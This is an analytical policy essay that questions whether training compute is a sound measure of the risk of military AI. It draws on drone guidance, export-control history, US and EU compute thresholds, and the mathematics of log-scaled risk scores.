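A guidance model only has to recognise a short list of objects and decide where to fly, while a general-purpose model has to respond to almost any request. The Fourth Law's drone recognises objects such as vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and a person picks which one to attack. Guidance doesn't require knowledge of what a tank is for, or a judgement about whether striking it is lawful or wise.

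Well-chosen data also reduces the work of training a model. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, has built a large set of consistently labelled battlefield images. A drone maker can train on only the images that match its drone's camera and flying height. CSIS reports that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate on drone video than a single comprehensive model. Foreign companies also want the data. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes Fedorov's offer in May 2026 to let partners train their models on "real data from a modern war" in return for faster development of autonomous systems.

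*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) makes a general objection to measuring risk by counting operations. It argues that risk comes from the combination of a model, the data it meets (including data supplied after training) and its user's purpose. One of its examples is a test in which a model must outline the object that a phrase describes. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

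The example shows that a specialised model can beat a larger general one, but it compares parameters rather than training compute. Another example also doesn't measure training compute directly. Over less than a year, the best accuracy among a group of image classifiers rose from 81.8% to 84.4%, while the operations required to process one image fell from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Using fewer operations per image does reduce training compute if the number of training images stays the same, so the evidence is relevant but indirect.

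The need to run on a drone also limits compute. If the onboard computer performs S operations per second and must process r images per second, the model can use at most S/r operations per image. Training takes about three times as many, for the forward and backward passes, so:

C ≤ 3 × (S / r) × n

Here n is the number of times the model processes an image during training. One-fourteenth of an H200's speed is about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If the model processes 30 images per second in use and training makes 300 passes over a million images, C can be at most 2.1 × 10^21, which has a logarithm of 21.3. To reach 10^25 operations with the same model and images, the developer would need about 1.4 million passes, long after a small model would have stopped improving. This limit is for an expensive onboard computer, and a guidance module that costs $50 would be far below it.

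More training compute can even make a detector less useful as part of a weapon. Gupta and colleagues note that newer designs beat the YOLO family by at least 17% on a standard detection test but are harder to train and don't suit the computers on small drones. An air force could run the newer designs on the ground to analyse reconnaissance footage, but a drone that has lost its connection has to run its detector on board, so the weaker YOLO models suit it better.

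### Cheap weapons and expensive targets

Gupta and Reddie argue that in a long war, what each strike costs the two sides matters more than how advanced their models are. An attacker gains if each strike costs the defender much more than it costs the attacker. The United States has much to lose because its forces rely on expensive equipment such as aircraft carriers and advanced fighter jets. An opponent could wear those forces down with cheap drones without matching American data centres.

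If each drone costs c and hits with probability p, the average cost of a hit is c/p, so guidance can lower the cost of a hit even though it raises the price of each drone. At an invented price of $500, a drone that a pilot steers throughout and that has a 15% chance of hitting costs about $3,300 per hit. Adding a $100 module that raises the chance to 75% lowers this to $800. If one hit in ten destroys a vehicle worth $2 million, the attacker spends about $33,000 per vehicle without the module and $8,000 with it. The ratio of the defender's loss to the attacker's spending rises from 60 to 250.

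In this example, the module pays for itself if it raises the chance of a hit from 15% to just over 18%. A mediocre model could achieve that, so an army has little reason to pay for a sophisticated one. Without AI, the exchange already favoured the attacker 60 to 1. The model multiplies that advantage by about four, but most of it comes from the price of the drone and the value of the target.

Defences can also change the result. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), counts 408,000 Russian drones hit since the start of the year, including more than 35,000 of the Shahed type, which Russia uses for long-range attacks. The count comes from one side in the war, though the ministry says it has video of every hit. If a defender can bring down a drone cheaply, the attacker loses more than the defender spends, however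 good the model on board.

### Defining a weapon by what it can do

Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponisation that does not include compute. A system qualifies if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain "a decisive asymmetric advantage" over an enemy, or to make either much easier. It also qualifies, whatever its maker intended, if it can already do these things or could after trivial modification. A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets does not qualify.

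The approach comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review a new weapon's foreseeable use and effects as well as its physical make-up. It avoids the compute term's main error because it can include a small targeting model and exclude a large model with no credible misuse. The largest models would often still qualify. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, so it surely can cause digital harm.

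The detector trained on Zhousidun is harder to classify. It was built for research, nobody knows what the dataset's makers intended, and it misses about three-quarters of the objects it is meant to detect. It probably falls outside the definition, but retraining it on a few hundred better images might change that. Deciding whether such retraining is a "trivial modification", and when an advantage becomes decisive, requires judgement.

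Gupta and Reddie would settle such questions with benchmarks, or standard tests of particular tasks. Each would specify a dataset, a scoring method, the conditions of use and the hardware. For target recognition, an evaluator might use xView, a public set of overhead images, and measure how many targets a model finds, and how many of its detections are correct, as the sensor gets worse. Other tests could cover navigation under jamming, or whether a group of drones finishes its task after losing some of its members. Gupta and Reddie want performance tests because knowledge tests, such as the WMDP questions, don't show whether a model can carry out a task.

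Under Gupta and Reddie's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American standards body, would design the tests. A secure version of the National AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers computing power, would run them on machines cut off from outside networks. The government would still use compute thresholds, but would base them on the test results.

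If tests show that a dangerous task needs only mid-range chips, officials can lower the export threshold to cover those chips. Lowering the threshold doesn't work for small weapons, because if the task needs only a $50 computer board, officials would have to control ordinary electronics.

### Who tests a secret weapon?

The proposal is for American policy, and Gupta and Reddie worry mainly that AI companies will influence the tests. They want evaluators independent of the companies, published methods, and a role for outside researchers and civil society. A treaty between rivals has a bigger problem, because neither China nor the United States would send a targeting model to the other for testing.

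The choice of test images could decide the result of an evaluation. The Zhousidun detector scored 0.926 on one set of images, which looks excellent, but 0.45 on another, which looks unusable. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that military models can fail in surroundings not covered in testing. A model that works in a European forest may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Evaluators would need images of many kinds of terrain, weather and camouflage, and would still not know how the model would perform in the next war.

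The most realistic test images are also secret. The Avengers team keeps a separate set for checking models, with tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. If Ukraine shared the set, developers could train on it, and Russia could learn which disguises Ukrainian models have trouble with. But while it stays secret, no one else can check the scores.

Access to the weapon itself is no easier. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software so that an enemy who captures a drone can't copy it. An inspector who could run that software freely could also find out how to defeat it. A score also applies only to the version the inspector saw. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, takes about a week to collect the sound of a new weapon, and its engineers then update every station remotely. An army could replace a targeting model just as quickly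 after an inspection.

For a very large model, a compute count is therefore easier to verify than a test score. But for a small detector, which a single chip can train quickly, inspectors could verify neither compute nor performance without the owner's help.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest a simpler criterion, based on a system's role. They would require extra oversight if a weapon system needs machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks such as misidentified targets, and if the AI contributes to decisions about lethal force. Inspectors could often check both conditions from a weapon's design and how an army uses it, without measuring performance. But the criterion only sorts systems into two groups. A loitering munition with a poor detector and one with an excellent detector would both need oversight, and regulators couldn't use the criterion to rank them.

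### Replies to the critique

Defenders of compute measures can fairly answer their critics that these measures were never meant to catch systems such as drone guidance. Gupta and Reddie themselves point out that the American government justified its 2023 threshold by the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of powerful cyberattacks, which are large-scale harms to which general-purpose models might contribute. In 2024, *Mind the Gap* objected that almost no existing model exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra have since done so.

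This is a good defence of a threshold for general-purpose models. It doesn't help Li and colleagues, whose formula is supposed to decide which AI systems count as weapons and therefore has to work for guided drones too.

Another reply is that small models depend on large ones, so a limit on large models would affect small ones too. A large model can label images, generate artificial ones or act as the teacher in distillation. As some evidence of dependence, CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on existing open vision models, and that the Avengers team developed models to help people label footage. But volunteers and private companies still did much of that labelling, and the report describes small models trained on small datasets rather than distilled from giant models. Open vision models are also already public, so a new limit on compute would not remove access to them.

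A drone may also be part of a much larger system. The Insider describes how software from the American company Palantir combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to help Ukrainian commanders plan operations. Li and colleagues don't specify whether to score the drone alone or the whole system. If the drone's own model has a compute logarithm of 18 and the system that chose its target uses a language model with a compute logarithm of 25, the drone's compute term depends on whether inspectors treat the two as one weapon.

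Much of a weapon's danger depends on how many there are and how much explosive they carry, and no measure of the model includes either, whether it is training compute or a benchmark score. In 2024, Ukraine built more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots fly by video. If each had flown with a 15% chance of hitting its target, they would have made about 225,000 hits. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, at 75%, would have made 7,500.

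### What a compute term can and cannot rank

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with documented AI or unmanned capabilities, using public information from 2019 to 2024. They class 14 as deployed, including the Russian Lancet and Turkish Kargu loitering munitions. Defense Llama and China's ChatBIT, both built on language models, had only been demonstrated. The list gives no compute figures and is now two years out of date, but it suggests that training compute is a poor indicator of risk for many of the first AI weapons to reach the battlefield.

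| Kind of system | What the compute term can rank | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models for cyberattack, intelligence or planning | Models of similar age whose compute differs by a factor of ten or more | Later training, safeguards and compute used at run time |
| Military versions of the same base model | Almost nothing, since they inherit the same compute | The military data and the intended use |
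| Control software trained in a simulator | Possibly versions trained in the same simulator | How closely the simulator matches reality |
| Onboard detectors and terminal guidance | Very little | Hit rate, price, numbers and payload |
| Autonomous weapons with no trained model | Nothing, since C is zero | The whole weapon |

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, can find and attack a target without further orders by homing in on radar signals. It relies on simple tracking rules, so it has no training compute to count.

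An inspector can therefore learn more from a high compute term than from a low one. A model with a logarithm of 26 probably has many abilities, some of them useful in war, while a logarithm of 18 could belong to a detector that counts deer or to one that guides a munition into a truck.

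## Compute limits in export controls and AI law

Governments treated computing power as a sign of military danger long before large language models existed. The United States restricted exports of fast computers during the Cold War because nuclear weapons designers, codebreakers and aircraft engineers relied on them. By the 1990s, American rules rated each machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the design of its processors. Exporters needed a licence to send machines above a set speed to certain countries.

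### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

In 1995 Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University examined these controls for the Clinton administration. Their study, *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls made sense only if some important military problems required fast computers, the countries of concern had the skills and resources to work on those problems, and officials could control the machines.

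They then looked for a range in which a threshold could work. The lower end was the speed of the fastest machines that officials could no longer control, because manufacturers sold them in large numbers, foreign companies made equivalents, or buyers could upgrade a slower model. To find the upper end, they matched military applications, such as weapons design and submarine detection, to the computer speed each needed. A threshold above those speeds would leave machines fast enough for these applications uncontrolled.

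The study found that exports of machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled effectively, and that the same would be true of machines of about 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. Many American military applications ran at around 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. A threshold could therefore be both useful and enforceable, but probably not for long, because the speed of uncontrollable machines would pass 10,000 MTOPS by about 1999 if it kept rising at that rate. Controls at this level also did not restrict the computing needed to design older kinds of weapons. American scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s with computers that performed only thousands of operations per second.

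New rules in 1996 let civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but limited military buyers in the same countries to 2,000. The limit therefore depended on who would use the machine, which the formula of Li and colleagues does not take into account. The distinction was hard to enforce. That year the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and Congress responded by requiring exporters to give advance notice of sales to these countries of machines above 2,000 MTOPS.

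The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the Stanford study in 1998. It said the study, on which the administration had relied, offered too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess what the countries of concern could do with them. The study had matched computing speeds to American applications, but a country with less experience of weapons testing might need more computing for the same job, or might be unable to do it at any speed.

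A second GAO report, in 2000, called the control system ineffective. Buyers could link many slow, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed a restricted machine, and the GAO considered MTOPS outdated. By 2002 the government had raised the 7,000 MTOPS threshold to 190,000, a 27-fold increase in six years. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which adds up the peak speeds of a computer's processors and gives more weight to vector processors, which suited scientific work. This measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more.

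Both measures are speeds, while training compute is a count of operations. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS performs about 7 × 10^9 operations per second, so it would need about eight years to perform the 1.8 × 10^18 operations used to train YOLOv5s, the small image detector. Eight such computers could do it in about a year. The comparison is rough because a theoretical operation is not exactly a FLOP. A limit on the speed of each machine doesn't limit C unless the number of machines or their running time is also limited.

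### Chip controls since 2022

AI developers mostly train models in 16-bit or smaller formats, which a 64-bit measure doesn't count. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce introduced another measure for exports to China. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's A100, this gives 312 × 16, or 4,992. The department restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

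Within months, Nvidia redesigned the A100 for Chinese customers to fit just under the threshold, whereas in the 1990s technology had overtaken the threshold. The new chip, the A800, had the same arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the condition on links and added a limit on performance relative to a chip's area, so that companies could not get round the rule by combining many small chips.

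The controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation, but they restricted the chips developers could buy rather than the models they could train. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies trained two leading models, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. This shows that a limit on chip speed is a poor way to keep a country below a given level of capability. The controls may still have had some effect, since the models might have been better with unrestricted chips.

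### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first rule to set a threshold for training compute itself, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A company had to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also had to report who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. The order did not ban training or releasing such a model.

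The order also required companies to report any computing cluster in one data centre that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold could train a model with 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in about 12 days. At 40% utilisation, it would take about a month.

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. A biological model could trigger the reporting duties with a thousandth of the compute of a general-purpose model. One reason may be that biological models become dangerous with less compute, because they learn directly from material that a weapon designer would use. Another may be that biological models were generally smaller, and officials wanted a threshold near the compute of the largest ones. Under either explanation, the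 same number of operations has to be interpreted differently in different fields.

This is awkward for a formula that gives every system the same α. If the order's two thresholds mark equal concern, a biological model should get an extra 3α to match a general-purpose model trained with a thousand times its compute. The data term could supply this, but only if the people who set its scale made biological data worth exactly 3α more than ordinary text. Drone guidance would need another, much larger adjustment.

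Donald Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

### The rule on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered chips and model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations to most countries. Published models were exempt because anyone could already download them.

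The framework sorted countries into three groups. Trusted allies could buy chips easily, countries of concern faced denials, and most others received quotas. The quotas addressed the GAO's earlier objection to rules about single machines by limiting the total computing power a country could import as well as the speed of each chip.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. The H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format, so it scores about 16,000 on the measure that the 2022 rule capped at 4,800.

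### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

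The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Its guidelines treat a lower number, 10^23, as a sign that a model is broad enough to count as general-purpose, but a model above that number that only transcribes speech, for example, would not qualify.

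The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a commercial model that an army adopts remains subject to the Act's rules for the civilian market. The EU exempted military systems because national security is the responsibility of member states and because lawmakers considered public international law a better framework for regulating lethal force. The Act is therefore a precedent for using the number of training operations to regulate AI, but lawmakers did not set its threshold of 10^25 operations to assess the risk of weapons.

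### The American dispute over 10^25

American states have mostly kept the compute threshold from Biden's revoked executive order. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a federal draft from June 2026 uses the same threshold. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

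The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification (Office of Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Developers' duties under the bill vary with their size (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

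Anthropic proposed a threshold ten times lower. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) recommends covering developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

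In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that large companies could absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. The leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, a hundred times the proposed cutoff of 10²⁵.

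That last figure is about right, since Epoch AI estimates 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra. A well-funded start-up could also afford a training run of 10^25 operations, which cost about $7 million in chip rental in 2024. But the financial conditions in Anthropic's June text would exempt most start-ups, however much compute they used. The complaint about small companies is therefore a much stronger objection to a bill that uses compute alone than to one that also keeps the financial conditions.

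Sacks also assumes that the threshold should follow the frontier. That makes sense if the purpose is to examine the newest and most capable models, which may have abilities nobody has seen before. But a threshold meant to catch every model that could do a particular kind of damage should fall as training methods improve. With the compute requirement halving every eight months, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below even Anthropic's cutoff.

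No one has shown that danger begins at any of these numbers. Transformer's 2024 defence of compute thresholds, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, suggested setting a threshold above the compute of GPT-4 and below the expected compute of GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests found nothing dangerous. A threshold set this way marks the range of compute in which people have already examined models. The method also relies on each generation using more compute than the last, but GPT-5 did not use more than GPT-4.5.

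### What is in force in December 2026

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Diffusion rule on model weights | 10^26 | Export licence | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, incident reports, security | In force |
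| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports | Passed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Risk management and independent evaluation | Bill |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25, plus a financial condition | Testing and independent evaluation | Proposal |

The federal government has also acted without a legal compute threshold. In June 2026 it limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and requested a delay to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation call this a de facto licensing scheme. Officials evidently don't need a compute count to identify a particular model that worries them. A count is more useful for setting duties that companies can foresee before they start training.

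### Treaty caps at 10^22 and 10^24

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal, but states would have to declare them and accept monitoring. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal, although that is well below every general threshold in American law and below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

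Under this treaty, compute alone would decide whether a training run could go ahead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI system that greatly exceeds human abilities, even if many harmless models are banned to avoid allowing one dangerous one. A crude cap is enough for this purpose, as long as no model trained below it could become superintelligent. A treaty on military AI has a different problem, because dangerous weapons can already use models trained with far less than 10^22 FLOP. YOLOv5s, for example, took about 5,500 times less.

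### A trigger or an amount of risk

Except for the treaty's ban and the export licences, these rules use compute as a trigger for closer inspection. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer has to report, test or open it to outside evaluators. The decision about what the developer may do with it depends on what they find. The leaked Anthropic bill would work in this way, judging by the account of Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models, and the Commerce Department could block one only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A high compute count would not be enough. (Critics said this made dangerous models too hard to stop, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite another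 part of the bill, on how far it would override state laws.)

Koessler and colleagues argue that three kinds of threshold should serve different purposes. Compute thresholds should identify models for scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. Capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, should determine when its developer must add safeguards or pause. Risk thresholds, which state the likelihood and severity of harm that society will accept, would be the ideal basis for a decision, but risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis. Compute indicates harm less directly than capability does, so they argue that it should not determine when a risky activity may proceed.

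Li and colleagues treat compute as an amount of risk that counts directly towards a system's legal tier, which this argument rules out. If a developer has tested a large model thoroughly and found it harmless, the finding does not affect the score, because none of the three terms covers test results. Under the AI Act, the developer could present this evidence to the Commission and ask to be released from the extra duties.

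These laws are a precedent for measuring training compute, but not for adding its logarithm to other terms in a risk score. A threshold only requires a measure that ranks models correctly. Testing whether C is above 10^25 gives the same result as testing whether log10(C) is above 25, and any other function that rises with C would work too. A score also requires the differences between models to be the right size, because it adds them to other quantities. Models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27 operations have the same status under the AI Act, but the logarithm adds 2α more to the second model's score, which might outweigh a large difference in autonomy.

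A risk score has the advantage of treating models with similar training compute similarly. Under the AI Act, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, while one trained with 9 × 10^24 is not. In a score, their compute terms would differ by only 0.09α. But Li and colleagues then divide the scores into legal tiers, so two nearly identical systems could still fall into different tiers.

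False positives also matter less when a threshold only triggers further testing, because the developer of a harmless model just pays for tests it did not need. Transformer argues that this is far cheaper than testing every new model, which would burden small companies most. Missing a dangerous model does more damage, and the second stage of testing can't correct the mistake because the model never reaches it. That gap may be tolerable for general-purpose models, but for military AI it would include most of the weapons in use.

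Compute could also matter in law without a formal threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge might treat training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm, or a regulator might use it in assessing a threat to national security. This is closer to a risk formula, because more compute would strengthen the case by degrees. But a court can hear opposing evidence and decide how much compute should count in each case, while a formula fixes that weight in advance.

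### Why some rules were easy to reverse

Gupta and Reddie argue that American policy is unstable because Washington never defined "weaponisation", so compute gradually became the objective instead of a proxy for it. When Commerce withdrew the diffusion framework, it discussed costs to industry and relations with other countries. It did not have to show that the dangerous uses had become less likely, because nobody had specified what they were. In their view, officials did the same in the H200 decision, choosing whatever threshold was convenient and justifying it as a security measure.

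The dispute over 10^25 partly supports them. Sacks objected to who would pay. Neither 10^25 nor 10^26 comes with an explanation of what a model becomes able to do at that point, which makes both thresholds hard to defend against someone who wants them moved.

Their explanation doesn't fit every case. Executive Order 14110 named the harms it was meant to prevent, but Trump still revoked it. The supercomputer controls rested on a detailed list of military applications, yet the threshold rose 27-fold in six years as ordinary computers got faster and manufacturers pressed for relief. Legal form may matter as much as definition, since a new president can withdraw an order or an agency's rule, while changing California's law takes a vote of the legislature. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Energy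 propose a new definition to replace its 10^26 threshold, but only Congress could approve the change.

A threshold that is hard to weaken is also hard to lower when training methods improve. States drafting a disarmament treaty would face the same choice, and they would also have to agree on α, β, γ and the boundaries between tiers. A state with large models and few drones would have good reason to ask for a small α. The other parties could not show that this value was wrong unless the treaty also defined the harm that the score is meant to measure.

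## What the logarithm does to a risk score

If a risk score used the raw count of training operations, that count would far outweigh every other term. Training the small detector YOLOv5s took about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10^26. If data sensitivity and autonomy each ran from 0 to 1 and every weight were 1, those two terms together would add at most 2 points to the detector's score of about 1,800,000,000,000,000,000. Changing its autonomy rating from fully supervised to fully autonomous would make no visible difference to the score.

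A smaller weight doesn't solve the problem. With an α of 10^−27, GPT-6 Astra gets a compute term of 0.94, which is comparable to the other two terms. But the language model with 70 billion parameters gets 0.0063, and YOLOv5s gets 0.0000000018. All but the very largest models get a compute term close to zero, and the terms for the language model and the detector are almost the same, although the language model took 3.6 million times as much compute.

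The logarithm of training compute is 18.2 for the detector, 24.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 27.0 for GPT-6 Astra. With a weight of 0.1, the compute terms are 1.8, 2.5 and 2.7. These differences still affect the score but no longer make the other terms irrelevant.

The abstract by Li and colleagues gives no reason for the logarithm. When people who build composite scores take a logarithm, their reason is usually statistical.

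### Advice on skewed indicators

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers scores that combine several measures of a country, such as its patents, schooling and internet access. It recommends putting the measures on a common scale before adding them. If an indicator is highly skewed, with most values bunched at the low end and a few very large ones, the handbook recommends transforming it first. One such transformation is the logarithm, which brings the very large values closer to the rest.

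JRC's *Step 3*, a set of training slides from the same centre, recommends as a rule of thumb capping only the outliers if an indicator has fewer than five, and taking the logarithm of every value if it has five or more. Training compute belongs in the second group, since Epoch AI had identified more than 200 models above 10^23 operations by 2025. *Step 3* also suggests checking whether a different treatment would change the final scores, which is worth doing for compute because the alternatives give very different results.

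Taking the logarithm turns values near zero into large negative numbers, as the OECD notes, and zero has no logarithm. Israel's Harpy has a C of zero, so its R would be undefined. A drafter could use log10(1 + C) instead, which gives the Harpy a compute term of 0 and leaves YOLOv5s at 18.2. But this puts about 18 points between a weapon with no trained model and one with a small detector. The gap is that large because one FLOP is a tiny unit, not because of any difference in danger.

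### Capping, ranking and rescaling

A drafter can rescale compute in several other ways. The table applies five of them to the same systems, with each result on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | log10(C) | Capped at 10^25 | Rank | Min–max on C | Min–max on log10(C) | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 18.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv5x | 19.3 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
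| 70-billion-parameter model | 24.8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Capping replaces every value above a limit with the limit. The Environmental Sustainability Index, one of the OECD's examples, lowers values above the 97.5th percentile to that level and raises values below the 2.5th percentile to that one. This works well when an extreme value is probably an error or an anomaly. But the extreme values of training compute are real, and they belong to the models that worry governments most. With a cap at 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-6 Astra have the same compute term, although GPT-6 Astra took about 25 times as much compute.

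Ranking ignores the distances between systems. It handles any outlier, but it puts YOLOv5s as far from YOLOv5x as YOLOv5x is from the 70-billion-parameter model. A system's score also depends on which others are in the list. If a state registered a hundred small detectors, every larger model would move up in rank without having changed.

Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the group and divides by the range. Applied to raw compute, it puts the largest model at 1 and nearly everything else near 0, which is the same fault a small α has. Applied to the logarithm, it spreads the systems out sensibly, but the scale changes whenever a larger model appears. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a new model used five times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, Llama 3.1 405B would fall from 0.84 to 0.78. A treaty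 with a cut-off at 0.8 would then move Llama out of a legal tier even though the model itself had not changed.

When new data arrive, the OECD's approach is to recalculate the old scores. A treaty body would probably prefer to fix the endpoints permanently, say at 10^18 and 10^27. The compute term would then be (log10(C) − 18) / 9, which is the ordinary logarithm with a different unit and weight.

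An S-shaped curve makes a more definite claim about where danger rises. The last column of the table uses this formula:

S = C / (C + M)

M is the curve's midpoint, where S equals 0.5, and here it is 10^25 operations. Far below the midpoint, extra compute makes almost no difference to S, and far above it S levels off near 1. The curve suits a single task better than a whole military. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* describes the chance of success at any given task as a curve of this kind when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, with harder tasks further along the scale. The midpoint for recognising a tank in drone footage would then be far lower than the midpoint for breaking into a well-defended network. A treaty body would need to set M separately for each task and have evidence for each value.

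Another set of JRC slides, JRC's *Step 3* (2018), lists the Box–Cox transformation among the treatments for outliers. This is a family of functions with an adjustable exponent, λ:

B = (C^λ − 1) / λ

With λ at 1, the values keep their original spacing. As λ approaches 0, B approaches the natural logarithm of C. A drafter can choose a λ between 0 and 1 to set how strongly the scale is compressed. With λ at 0.1, a system trained with 10^27 operations gets a value about 8 times that of a system trained with 10^18, whereas on the base-10 logarithmic scale it gets 1.5 times as much. The skew in the data is a good reason to compress it, but it doesn't show that a logarithm compresses it by the right amount.

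### Equal steps for tenfold increases

Multiplying compute by ten adds the same amount to the score wherever the system starts:

α log10(10C) − α log10(C) = α

Doubling compute always adds 0.30α to the score, and a thousandfold increase adds 3α. But a fixed number of extra operations adds less the larger the training run. Adding 10^24 operations to a run of 10^18 raises the score by 6α, while adding them to a run of 10^24 raises it by 0.30α, and to a run of 10^26 by only 0.004α. A single extra operation adds about 0.43α / C, which is a billion times smaller at 10^27 than at 10^18.

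This can make sense in an index of national development, because an extra $1,000 of income probably does more for a poor family than for a rich one. It's harder to see why an extra 10^24 operations should matter less because a defence ministry has already used a hundred times as many.

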